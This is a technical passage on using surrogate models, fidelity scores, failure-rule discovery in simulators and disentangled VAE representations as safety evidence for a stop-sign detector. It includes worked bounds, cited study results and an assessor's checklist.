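A safety case needs to get from a finding about the surrogate to a claim about the network. Call a decision unsafe if it violates the requirement for that frame, for example by missing a stop sign within 80 metres. On any frame where the network's decision is unsafe, either the surrogate's decision is unsafe too, or the two models disagree. Counting frames therefore gives

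network's unsafe rate ≤ surrogate's unsafe rate + disagreement rate.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same step in *Escaping Parameter Space* to bound a network's error rate. The step requires no assumption about how either model works, but all three rates must apply to the same population of frames.

If the surrogate misses 2% of the stop signs and disagrees with the detector on 1% of the frames that contain one, the detector misses at most 3%. That would meet the requirement in Hawkins's example, which allows 5%. However, the disagreement rate has to be measured only on frames with a stop sign. If one frame in 200 contains a sign, a 1% disagreement rate over all frames could include every frame with a sign, and the 3% bound would no longer follow.

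The engineer can tighten the bound by looking at the direction of each disagreement. Only frames where the surrogate reports a sign and the detector does not can raise the detector's miss rate above the surrogate's. If these make up 0.3% of the frames with a sign, the detector's miss rate is at most 2.3%.

Measuring disagreement takes no labels, because the engineer only has to run both models on the same frames. Estimating the surrogate's unsafe rate requires other evidence. If that evidence is a labelled test set, the engineer could run the network on it directly and skip the surrogate. The bound on the network's unsafe rate is useful when the surrogate has some guarantee that nobody can establish for the network directly, such as a mathematical proof or a tighter statistical guarantee. Even then, the bound only limits the rate of unsafe decisions per frame. A guarantee for a moving car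 needs more, because each decision affects which frames the camera records next.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, tried this with statistical guarantees. For one set of surrogates they used compressed models, because theory gives a tighter guarantee for a model that takes few bits to describe. They then added an upper limit on the disagreement, estimated from unlabelled images. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small photographs in ten classes:

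| | Guaranteed limit on the surrogate's error | Guaranteed limit on the network's error | Network's measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.45% | 3.45% | 0.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.15% | 35.06% | 5.84% |

The limit for the CIFAR-10 network is six times its measured error, and disagreement accounts for about 15 of the 35 percentage points. Bazinet and colleagues obtained their tightest limits, 1.79% and 17.36%, with surrogates that had the same architecture as the target network and were trained on a random part of the data. These surrogates were therefore no easier to read than the network itself.

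Göring and colleagues build their surrogate from the network's last inner layer. The surrogate classifies an image by a vote among the training images whose representations in that layer are most similar to its own. The resulting limit is 12.4% for one network on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% for one on a similar dataset with 100 classes. Both papers assume that the test images are drawn independently from the population in which the network will operate, which is no longer true when a car moves to a new country.

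### Rare misses and the size of the test

If a network's failures are rare, a surrogate can agree with it on 99% of inputs and still reproduce none of those failures. Suppose a detector misses the stop sign in 50 of 10,000 frames that each contain one. A surrogate with 99% agreement disagrees with the detector on 100 frames, which can include all 50 misses. The surrogate would then report a sign in every frame where the detector missed one, so an engineer could not use it to learn why the detector misses signs.

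The bound still holds in this example. If the other 50 disagreements are misses by the surrogate, its unsafe rate is 0.5%, and the bound limits the detector's unsafe rate to 1.5%, compared with a true rate of 0.5%. A surrogate can therefore be accurate enough to bound the failure rate even if it is useless for explaining the failures.

If the network makes *m* misses and the surrogate disagrees with it on *d* frames, the surrogate must reproduce at least *m* − *d* of the misses, but it may reproduce none if *d* is larger than *m*. To be sure from the overall agreement rate alone that the surrogate reproduces at least 45 of the 50 misses, the engineer would need at most five disagreements in 10,000 frames, or 99.95% agreement. Checking the 50 frames directly is far easier.

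Fidelity reports should give a separate figure for the frames on which the network is wrong. Unlike the overall rate, this figure requires labels, and it is usually calculated from few frames. If the network makes 50 independent misses and the surrogate reproduces all of them, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the surrogate would reproduce at least 94% of such misses in general.

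Hazardous cases also need their own figure because, like heavy rain in a mostly dry data set, they are too rare to affect the overall rate much. These are the frames in which a mistake by the network would be dangerous, whether or not it makes one, such as a frame showing a stop sign 30 metres ahead on a wet road. Engineers can list them from the hazard analysis before the network has failed on any of them.

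The size of the test also limits what an engineer can claim. Suppose the safety case needs a disagreement rate of at most one in 100,000, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* independent frames is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting *p* to 1/100,000 and requiring this chance to be at most 5% gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 299,600.

So the engineer needs about 300,000 frames with no disagreements. The exact binomial limit that Bazinet and colleagues use gives the same number. One disagreement raises the requirement to about 474,000 frames, and two raise it to about 630,000.

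A camera that records ten frames per second collects 300,000 frames in under eight and a half hours, but those frames are not independent. Successive frames show the same sign in the same weather, and whatever makes the models disagree on one frame is likely to affect the next. Counting each approach to a sign as one observation is safer. A car that meets a stop sign every mile would then have to drive 300,000 miles to collect 300,000 observations.

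The calculation also assumes that the engineer chose the surrogate before looking at these frames. If the engineer picks the best of 20 surrogates on the same frames, the allowed chance of wrongly passing each one must be 20 times smaller, which takes about 599,000 frames.

Readable surrogates fall far short of such a target. AtomEx's scorecards reached 98.4% agreement, or about one disagreement in 60. Even close copies of a network can fall short. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models with versions of themselves that stored each number in only 4 bits, and the lowest upper limit they could establish on the disagreement was about 2%. A claim of one disagreement in 100,000 is realistic only for a surrogate built to be almost identical to the network, and such a surrogate will seldom be simple enough to read.

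### What a high score can hide

A surrogate may match the network closely and still be a poor guide to the task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines a network's *linearity score* as the *R²* between its outputs and those of the best linear surrogate. One network predicted medical insurance costs and had a linearity score of 0.92. The table compares each model's predictions with the true costs:

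| Model | *R²* against the true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate accounts for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but it predicts costs less well than a linear model fitted without the network. This is partly because the network's advantage comes from curves and interactions that no linear model can express. The surrogate also reproduces the linear trend in the network's errors, which is the only difference between the two linear models when they are fitted to the same records. We therefore can't infer the network's accuracy from the surrogate's, or the reverse.

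Eshbaugh then trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 both in that range and among the 10% with the highest incomes. The network predicted prices more accurately than its surrogate in the middle range, but less accurately in the high-income group. The fidelity score therefore stayed the same even though the network had got worse. Among the 10% with the lowest incomes, the score fell to 0.289. These were small networks on tabular data, but they illustrate why a fidelity score measured under training conditions cannot replace a test under new ones.

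An explanation can also be bad even when its surrogate agrees with the network on the final decision. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, studied methods that explain an image classifier through a few directions in its inner representation. Each direction is supposed to correspond to a concept, which has an importance for each class. Scoring such an explanation requires a surrogate that turns it back into outputs. One earlier measure left out the importances, so it gave a perfect score even when Kumar and Ahuja replaced them with random numbers.

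SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness) multiplies the strength of each concept by its importance and adds the results to get a score for each class. It then compares the surrogate's scores with the network's for every class, not just the top one. One of its two metrics is the average difference between the raw scores. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1. If the detector gives a stop sign 0.90 and "no sign" 0.10, and the surrogate gives 0.55 and 0.45, both rank the stop sign first, but the probability distance is 0.35. A car that brakes only above a confidence of 0.80 would brake on the detector's output but not on the surrogate's.

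Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF by corrupting an explanation known to be perfect, the weights of the network's own last layer. With random importances, the surrogate still picked the same top class as the network on 97.5% of images, but the probability distance rose from 0 to 0.862, so SURF detected the damage. An evaluator who checked only the top class would have rated the random importances an excellent explanation.

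Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven published methods on a classifier of everyday photographs. The method with the highest agreement on the top class (99.7%) had a probability distance of 0.384, while the lowest distance among the seven was 0.195. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The test puts methods whose importances were never meant to be added up at a disadvantage, and it covers only the network's last layer. Despite its name, SURF measures fidelity rather than faithfulness, since it compares outputs without intervening on the causes.

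High fidelity can support a causal claim if it also holds on the inputs that an intervention produces. Let *x* be a frame with a stop sign and *x′* the same frame with the lettering painted out, and suppose the surrogate's confidence is within *α* of the network's on both. The change in the network's confidence from *x* to *x′* then differs from the surrogate's by at most 2*α*. If the surrogate's confidence drops by 0.60 and *α* is 0.05, the network's must drop by between 0.50 and 0.70. Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Distill n' Explain*, prove a bound with the same 2*α* term for networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

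An average fidelity score does not supply *α*, because *α* must cover the altered frame as well as the original. AtomEx's scorecards matched the target network on ordinary pictures but rarely predicted when an edit would change the network's decision. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar result for open language models that stand in for closed ones. Neither matching predictions nor similar internal mechanisms implied that the same inputs mattered in both models. The paper recommends testing a surrogate at the level of analysis it will be used for.

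### Explanations that change between runs

LIME alters an image at random, so two runs on the same image can give different coefficients. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this variation by running LIME several times with the same patches and ranking the patches by importance in each run. The score is the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs, and it equals 1 if the order never changes.

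LIME's explanations of ordinary photographs sometimes vary only modestly between runs. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and compared the rankings of the ten most important patches. LIME scored 0.889 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Two variants that fill the removed patches with realistic content scored 0.852 and 0.723, so more realistic images did not make the explanations more stable.

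A good fidelity score does not rule out this instability. In another experiment on the census records, Burger fitted LIME's linear surrogate to different samples around the same person. Simply drawing a new sample changed the most important feature in 8% of cases, and shuffling all the features independently changed it in 20.4%. The squared disagreement on real records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. This is another example of the Rashomon effect, this time in the surrogate's coefficients rather than in AtomEx's groups.

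*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each patient to reduce the effect of random sampling. Repetition cannot correct an error that every run shares, such as image patches that cut a sign in half. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) treats stability, fidelity and locality as separate problems, where locality means whether the explanation is specific to the input in question. Someone can also build a model that misleads the local surrogates fitted to it.

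*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these properties on the same explanations. The researchers took 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four data sets, and made 50 versions of each with some patches blacked out. Two models rated how clearly each version showed lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. One was MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and the other was a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. The researchers then fitted a surrogate to predict how each rating changed as patches were blacked out.

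Surrogates made of boosted decision trees reached an average *R²* of 0.85 for MedSAM and 0.51 for the vision-language model. A linear surrogate of the kind LIME uses reached only 0.53 on MedSAM, so part of the higher fidelity came from using a model that is harder to read.

Mollapour and colleagues also measured whether a concept's rating changed more when they hid more of the evidence for it. For the vision-language model on one of the data sets, the two measures ranked the concepts in opposite orders:

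| Concept | Surrogate's *R²* | Correlation between hidden evidence and change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Blood vessels | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Optic disc | 0.74 | 0.17 |

An assessor who saw only the *R²* would trust the explanation for the optic disc, although the disc's rating depended only weakly on whether the disc was visible. Ten images are too few to say how common this is, and Mollapour and colleagues add that neither measure proves causation. When they changed an image's contrast or hid part of it in a further test, the surrogate for the optic disc sometimes had a negative *R²*, which means that a constant would have predicted the ratings better.

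### A checklist for an assessor

An assessor who receives a surrogate as safety evidence can work through these steps:

1. Write down the claim about the network and the population of inputs it covers. Reject a fidelity score from any other population unless the safety case argues separately that it carries over.
2. Check that the frames used for scoring come from drives that played no part in fitting the surrogate or choosing it from several candidates.
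3. Ask for the score of a constant predictor, or of a one-line rule, on the same frames.
4. Ask for counts as well as percentages on the network's errors and on each hazardous case from the hazard analysis. Recalculate the confidence limits with drives or approaches, not frames, as the independent observations.
5. Separate the disagreements in which only the network is unsafe from those in which only the surrogate is.
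6. If the argument uses the transfer bound, find out where the surrogate's unsafe rate comes from and why the engineers could not measure the network's in the same way.
7. Look at a random selection of the generated inputs, and ask what share of them violates stated physical constraints.
8. Have the engineers replace the explanation's importances with random numbers. If the score barely changes, it is no evidence for the explanation.
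9. Have them repeat a local explanation about 20 times with new samples, then with different patches. Do not accept a conclusion that depends on a ranking that changes.
10. For any claim about what causes the network's output, ask for an experiment in which the engineers changed that property in the input and ran the network itself.

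## Finding rules that describe when a detector fails

A surrogate can predict whether the stop-sign detector's answers will be right, instead of imitating them. It takes a description of the scene, such as "heavy rain, sign 60 metres away", and outputs "success" or "failure". Fitting it requires the true answer for every scene, which a simulator can supply because its settings determine where the sign is.

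To find such rules, an engineer has a simulator draw 1,000 random scenes and record the weather, time of day and distance to the sign in each. The engineer runs the detector on the images, marks each result as a success or a failure, and fits a small decision tree that predicts the result from the recorded conditions. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "the detector fails in 60% of scenes with heavy rain and a sign more than 50 metres away". To test a rule, the engineer draws new scenes that satisfy it and counts the failures again. If the failure rate is similar, the engineer can retrain the detector on such scenes and test it on further ones.

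The *precision* of a failure rule is the share of scenes matching the rule in which the detector fails. Its *recall* is the share of all failures that match the rule. High precision is enough to direct testing and retraining, but concluding that the detector is reliable in all other scenes also requires high recall.

### Rules from a driving game

*A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) describes its test scenes in Scenic, a language in which a short program defines a range of scenes. One program puts a car on a striped traffic island, 5 to 20 metres from the camera, at some time between 6:00 and 18:00. Each run draws random values within these limits, along with a random car model, colour and weather. The video game Grand Theft Auto V then renders the image.

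The target network was SqueezeDet, a detector that draws boxes around cars, trained on 10,000 images from the game. An image counted as a success if its F1 score was above 0.8. The F1 score is 2*T* / (2*T* + *F* + *M*), where *T* is the number of cars found, *F* the number of false boxes and *M* the number of cars missed. With one car in the image, a single false box lowers the score to 0.67, so the image is a failure. With four cars, the detector can miss one and still score 0.86, so some successes may include a missed car.

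For each of four scenarios, Kim and colleagues fitted rules to 950 images and held back another 950 for testing. One method was an ordinary decision tree. The other, called anchors, starts from a single scene and looks for a few conditions under which almost every scene gets the same predicted label. Anchors require many predictions, and rendering an image for each would be slow, so they first fitted a random forest to predict from the scene description whether the detector would succeed, then ran anchors on the forest. Any precision guarantee from anchors therefore applies to the forest, so the rules have to be tested separately on the detector.

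They also looked in one of the detector's inner layers for patterns of active units shared by many successes or by many failures, and fitted rules to these narrower groups. The table gives the best rule of each kind. The success rates come from the held-back images, and the failure rates from 500 new images that satisfied the rule.

| Scenario | Success rate, all scenes | Success rate, best success rule | Failure rate, all scenes | Failure rate, best failure rule |
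|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | 65.3% | 89.4% | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car partly hiding another | 72.3% | 82.3% | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging, sun ahead | 61.7% | 79.4% | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Car cutting in, another over the middle line | 89.6% | 96.2% | 10.4% | 57.3% |

All four of the best success rules used the activation patterns, but only one of the best failure rules did. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between failures and any one pattern.

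On the traffic island, the detector did well when the other car was more than about 11 metres away. The failure rule describes one car model, the Pranger, when it is within 8.84 metres. A tester would probably have looked for failures among distant cars first, so the rule is a useful lead.

But the rule covers few of the failures. The game offered 14 car models, so if each was equally likely, the rule matches at most about 7% of scenes and accounts for at most 18% of the failures. Kim and colleagues found that failure rules had very low recall on the held-out images, in some cases zero. The success rules don't make up for this, because even the best one for this scenario leaves a failure rate of 10.6%.

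### Starting from failures on real images

Kim and colleagues could find only failures that occur on rendered images. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) starts from real photographs that a network got wrong. Its method, SEDE, expresses what those photographs have in common as rules about simulator settings. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues tested SEDE on three networks for monitoring people in cars. Two classify which way a head is turned, and the third locates 27 points on a face.

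SEDE first computes a heatmap for each photograph on which a network failed. The heatmap records how much each unit in an inner layer contributed to the output. SEDE then groups photographs with similar heatmaps, assuming that the network failed on them for the same reason. This produced 31 clusters across the three networks.

For each cluster, SEDE then runs three searches with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine simulator settings and keep the best results. The first search looks for varied simulated faces whose heatmaps fall within the cluster. The second looks for similar faces on which the network fails, and the third for the closest faces on which it succeeds. A rule learner compares the failures with these successes and produces conditions such as "head turned more than 50 degrees to the side".

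The rule learner ignores any setting that has the same range in failures and successes. If every face in a cluster is looking up, for example, "looking up" does not separate the two groups, so SEDE adds it to the rule afterwards. Such a condition limits where the rule applies, but an engineer should not read it as a cause of failure.

Fahmy and colleagues obtained rules for 26 clusters and generated 500 new images from each rule:

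| Network | Accuracy on random simulated images | Accuracy on images matching a rule | Accuracy on real images | The same after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head direction, simple simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% | 51.7% | 56.2% |
| Head direction, detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 51.0% | 69.7% |
| Points on the face | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% | 80.1% | 86.1% |

For 25 of the 26 rules, accuracy was significantly lower than on random images. The difference is still significant for 21 rules if we divide the 5% significance threshold by 26 to allow for the number of tests.

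Fahmy and colleagues retrained the networks with 50 added simulated images per rule. When they added the same number of random simulated images instead, accuracy on real photographs fell for two of the networks and rose by only 4.5 percentage points for the third, so the rules did select useful images. The gains are probably somewhat inflated because they retrained each network three times and kept the version that scored best on the test photographs, though they did the same with the random images. The photographs for the head-direction networks showed only two people, one for training and one for testing, so those rules describe failures on a single real face.

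Failed images can be clustered without using the target network's internals. *SAFE* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) groups them using features from a separate, general-purpose image network. This took about 3 minutes, compared with 16 to 65 minutes for the heatmap method. In simulated tests of three networks, the clusters also covered more of the settings around which errors were likely (92%, 64% and 80%, compared with 71%, 50% and 60% for the heatmap method). However, because the features come from another network, the clusters are not evidence of how the target network processes the images. An engineer also still has to look at about five images from each cluster to work out what they share.

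### Scene attributes from vision-language models

Real photographs rarely come with a list of scene attributes, and labelling them by hand is expensive. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to label pedestrians by attributes such as age and clothing colour. They then searched for combinations of attributes with high miss rates. In one public collection of driving images, the worst of the top five groups contained 14% of the pedestrians. The detector missed an estimated 22.1% of the pedestrians in that group, 16.4 percentage points more than average. Gannamaneni and colleagues had removed pedestrians who occupied few pixels, so the result does not cover most distant ones.

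CLIP's labels contain many errors. When the researchers checked 60 images per attribute by hand, they estimated that CLIP recognised only 23% to 66% of the brightly dressed pedestrians, depending on the data set. Wrong labels put pedestrians in the wrong groups, which makes a detector's weakness look smaller than it is.

Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in dark clothing and 10% of the others. If 70% of the "dark" labels and 90% of the "not dark" labels are right, the measured miss rates are 24% and 12%. Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse this mixing. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of "dark" and "not dark" labels that are right, and *u* and *v* the miss rates measured in those two groups. Then

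true miss rate in dark clothing = (*b* × *u* − (1 − *a*) × *v*) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

Here this gives (0.9 × 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.12) / 0.6 = 30%. If *a* + *b* is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information and the result is meaningless.

They tested the correction on portraits with reliable human labels, using a classifier that should recognise a person in every image. The classifier often failed when people wore hats. For women in hats, the measured failure rate was 38%, the corrected rate 61% and the true rate 69%. For people in hats without beards, the correction overshot, giving 69% when the true rate was 51%. Before correction, people with hats and pale skin had the highest measured failure rate, but CLIP's skin labels were too unreliable to support that rule, and the correction removed it.

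The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's errors, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this does not always hold. For example, a distant pedestrian in poor light is hard for both the detector and the labelling model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that small vision-language models represent even the presence of an object less clearly as its distance grows. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), several models made the most errors on which way a baby seat was facing. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that models also report hazards that are not in the image, such as wet roads. A rule that attributes the detector's failures to wet roads could therefore come entirely from the labelling model's errors. To check, an engineer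 can hand-label a random sample of the detector's successes and another of its failures, then compare the automatic labels' error rates between the two samples.

Newer systems also let a language model propose the attributes. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) gave a GPT model pairs of images and asked how they differed. The answers can include background properties that nobody had thought to list. The system then labels every image and searches through combinations of the labels.

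Combinations of labels cannot express every relation between objects. For example, "bicycle" and "partly hidden" leave out what hides the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write whole hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a vision-language model score how well each object fits them. On a benchmark of failure types defined by experts, an average of 7.3 of the ten best-matching objects belonged to the right type, compared with 6.3 for HiBug2. The benchmark replaces all other detector errors with correct answers, so it does not test how either system handles errors that fit no type. Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector with extra weight on partly hidden bicycles. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images.

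### How a rule can mislead

**Attributes that vary together** can replace each other in a rule. The best success rule for the traffic island used the car's x coordinate on the game's map instead of its distance. The coordinate had to be at least −198.1, which meant a distance of more than 11 metres because the camera never moved. The rule would be meaningless at any other location. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which audits medical image classifiers, looks for attributes that coincide with a much higher error rate. If rain and darkness usually occur together, both pass that test even if only darkness causes errors.

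When two attributes are strongly correlated in the data and give equally precise rules, the rules alone may not show which attribute affects the detector. Researchers can test this by changing one attribute while keeping the other fixed. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes such a test, in which researchers moved a pedestrian around a simulated scene and left everything else unchanged. The network did better on closer pedestrians, but its performance was not symmetric across the scene, so distance was not the only factor.

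A rule cannot include a cause that nobody recorded. In the scenario where one car partly hides another, the game added pedestrians that the Scenic program did not specify, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues could neither remove the pedestrians nor obtain data about them, which they suspect is why anchors did not outperform trees in this scenario. Fahmy and colleagues could not produce rules for 5 of their 31 clusters. For one of these, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw.

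When a cause of failure is missing from the scene descriptions, the detector can succeed on one scene and fail on another with the same description. An engineer can test for such causes by rendering one description many times while varying everything it leaves out. If the detector fails on only some of these renderings, comparing the failures with the successes may suggest an attribute to add to the descriptions before refitting the rule.

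A network can perform differently on simulated images than on real ones. The network that locates points on faces was right on 80.1% of real images but only 43.2% of simulated ones, while both head-direction networks did much better on simulated images. A failure rate measured in a simulator therefore cannot be used to estimate the failure rate on the road.

An engineer can test a rule found in simulation by running the detector on real images that match it. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) searches labelled data for scenes that fit a Scenic program, and *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) extends the search to time series data. If the detector fails no more often on the matches than on other real images, the rule probably describes a weakness that exists only in simulation. For rare conditions, there may be too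 few matches to tell.

**Rules fitted to few failures** may describe a coincidence. Suppose a detector fails on a random 10% of images. A group of ten images then has a 1.3% chance of containing at least four failures. HiBug2 keeps groups as small as ten, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it produced 3,666 groups. If all of them were that small, about 47 would have an observed failure rate of 40% or more by chance.

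Such a rule usually changes when the engineer refits it to a different sample, and its failure rate falls back to the average on new scenes. In Kim and colleagues' scenario with a car cutting in, the detector failed on 9.9% of new images that matched one of their decision-tree rules, slightly below the 10.4% for the scenario as a whole. When no new images are available, Zhang and colleagues test whether errors become more common as objects fit a hypothesis more closely. They rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent, and had too few examples to reach a conclusion about cars largely hidden by trees.

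A rule can also pass the test on new scenes but match too few scenes to matter. The best failure rule for the car cutting in specifies the models of three cars and three ranges of colour. The detector failed on 57.3% of new images that matched the rule, so the weakness is real. But if models and colours are drawn evenly and independently, only about one scene in 180,000 matches. Kim and colleagues report that the rule covers 87.1% of the feature space. That figure cannot be the share of scenes that match, because the detector would then fail in about half of all scenes, and it fails in only 10.4%.

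## Learning a representation with separate factors and testing the separation

The failure rules in the previous section required a record of the rain, the distance and every other relevant factor in each scene. A disentangled representation, learned from the images, is meant to encode each of these factors in its own latent variable. Most attempts to learn one start from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and rebuild images. An autoencoder can rebuild images well even when its latent variables mix several factors, so engineers have to test for separation directly.

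### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The *encoder* compresses an image into a few latent variables, perhaps ten, and the *decoder* rebuilds the image from them. Ten numbers cannot store every pixel of a road scene, so the trained encoder tends to keep whatever helps most in rebuilding typical images, such as the course of the road and the brightness of the sky.

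A plain autoencoder can leave gaps between the latent values it uses, and the decoder may turn a value in a gap into nonsense, which is a problem for an engineer who wants to increase the rain gradually. To avoid this, the encoder in a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable. During training, the VAE draws a random value from the normal distribution they define, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from that value, so nearby values must produce similar images. Training also pulls these distributions towards a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), which keeps the values for different images close together. After training, engineers usually use the means as the representation.

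For an image *x* and latent variables *z*, training maximises the average over all images of

log *p(x|z)* − *β* × KL(*q(z|x)* ‖ *p(z)*).

The first term, averaged over the random draws of *z*, is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. In the second term, *q(z|x)* is the encoder's distribution for this image, *p(z)* is the standard normal distribution, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. An ordinary VAE sets *β* to 1, while the *beta-VAE*, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a larger value.

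For one latent variable with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the divergence is ½ × (*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²). If the encoder outputs *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1 for every image, the divergence is zero, but the variable carries no information. With *μ* = 1.5 and *σ* = 0.2, the divergence is 2.25. Encoding information precisely therefore increases the divergence, which is multiplied by *β* in the training loss.

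Suppose that recording a sign's position adds an average penalty of 2.25 and improves the reconstruction term by 5. The improvement outweighs the penalty when *β* = 1, but setting *β* = 4 raises the penalty to 9, so training favours a vaguer record of the position, or none. A distant sign covers few pixels, so rebuilding it correctly barely improves the reconstruction term. A beta-VAE may therefore discard information about the sign and keep information about the sky, even though the detector in Hawkins's example has to find signs 80 metres away.

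### Why a larger beta can separate factors

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the average divergence into three parts:

average KL = information about the image + total correlation + mismatch of each variable with the standard normal.

*Total correlation* measures how far the latent variables are from being statistically independent. If rain and sign position vary independently in the data, a representation that mixes them may have dependent latent variables, and a larger *β* penalises that dependence more heavily. But it also penalises the information the latent variables carry about the image, so a large *β* destroys detail.

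Chen and colleagues therefore built the β-TCVAE, a variant that applies the larger weight to total correlation alone. On drawings of simple shapes and computer-generated faces, it separated the factors better than the beta-VAE at high values of *β* and also modelled the images better. However, they report that half of its training runs could still perform poorly.

The penalty also acts on the randomly drawn values, while engineers use the means. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) compared the two in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. As they strengthened the penalties, the drawn values generally became less correlated, but the means became more correlated for most methods.

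### Scoring the separation

To score a representation, an engineer needs images for which the true factors are known, for example from a simulator. The *mutual information gap* (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced, starts from the mutual information between each latent variable and each factor. This is the amount by which knowing the latent variable reduces uncertainty about the factor. The score is

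MIG = average over factors of (highest mutual information − second highest) / entropy of the factor,

where entropy is the uncertainty about the factor before anyone looks at the latent variables. A factor with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit.

Take an invented representation with three latent variables and two such factors. The entries are mutual information in bits:

| Factor | *z*₁ | *z*₂ | *z*₃ | Gap |
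|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (yes or no) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Side of the road the sign is on | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The MIG is (0.80 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.45. The second gap is small because two latent variables, *z*₂ and *z*₃, encode which side the sign is on. An engineer who changed only *z*₂ to move the sign would leave *z*₃ at its old value.

Another common metric, DCI Disentanglement, measures whether each latent variable's importance for predicting the factors is concentrated on a single factor. Each of the three variables here is important for predicting only one factor, so the score is 1, the maximum.

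The MIG can also be high when DCI Disentanglement is low. Suppose *z*₁ takes four values, one for each combination of rain and side, and the other variables carry no information about either factor. Each factor then has a gap of 1 bit, so the MIG is 1, but DCI Disentanglement is 0 if *z*₁ is equally important for both factors. An engineer who relied on the MIG would therefore accept a model that can't be used to change the rain alone.

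Such extreme cases may be uncommon in practice, since Locatello and colleagues found that the two metrics ranked trained models similarly. Still, Tonnaer, in a thesis on disentanglement, takes the variety of metrics as a sign that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. An assessor should therefore ask which failures a score can detect.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee separation from unlabelled images without further assumptions about the model and the data. They proved this by constructing a second set of factors that explains the same images equally well.

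Let rain *r* and darkness *d* be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

*u* = (*r* + *d*) / √2 and *v* = (*r* − *d*) / √2.

The variables *u* and *v* are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that receives them can first recover *r* and *d*, then generate the same image. The two descriptions therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities, so training cannot determine which is right. If rain increases from 1 to 2 while darkness stays at 0, both *u* and *v* rise from 0.71 to 1.41, so neither controls rain alone.

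The argument extends to independent factors with other continuous distributions. The proof converts each factor to a standard normal variable, rotates the results and converts them back. Infinitely many rotations give a description in which every new number depends on every original factor.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, so a particular method could still succeed on particular images if its built-in biases suited them. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points on each of seven data sets. The images showed simple shapes, toy figures and computer-drawn objects, including cars.

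The choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variation in separation scores. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. With a lucky starting point, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good setting.

They also looked for a way to pick the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and similar measures showed no consistent relationship with how well a model separated the factors. Settings chosen on one data set did little better than random settings on another, matching or beating a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials. An engineer with a million unlabelled road images could therefore train a model that separates the factors well and be unable to recognise it.

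### Assumptions and labels that settle the choice

One response is to assume more about how factors affect images. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that different factors change the image in orthogonal directions, and that every combination of factor values is possible. If two factors can each range freely between fixed limits, their possible values form a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees produces a diamond, in which the range of one coordinate depends on the value of the other. This breaks the second assumption. Bending the diamond back into a square generally breaks the first.

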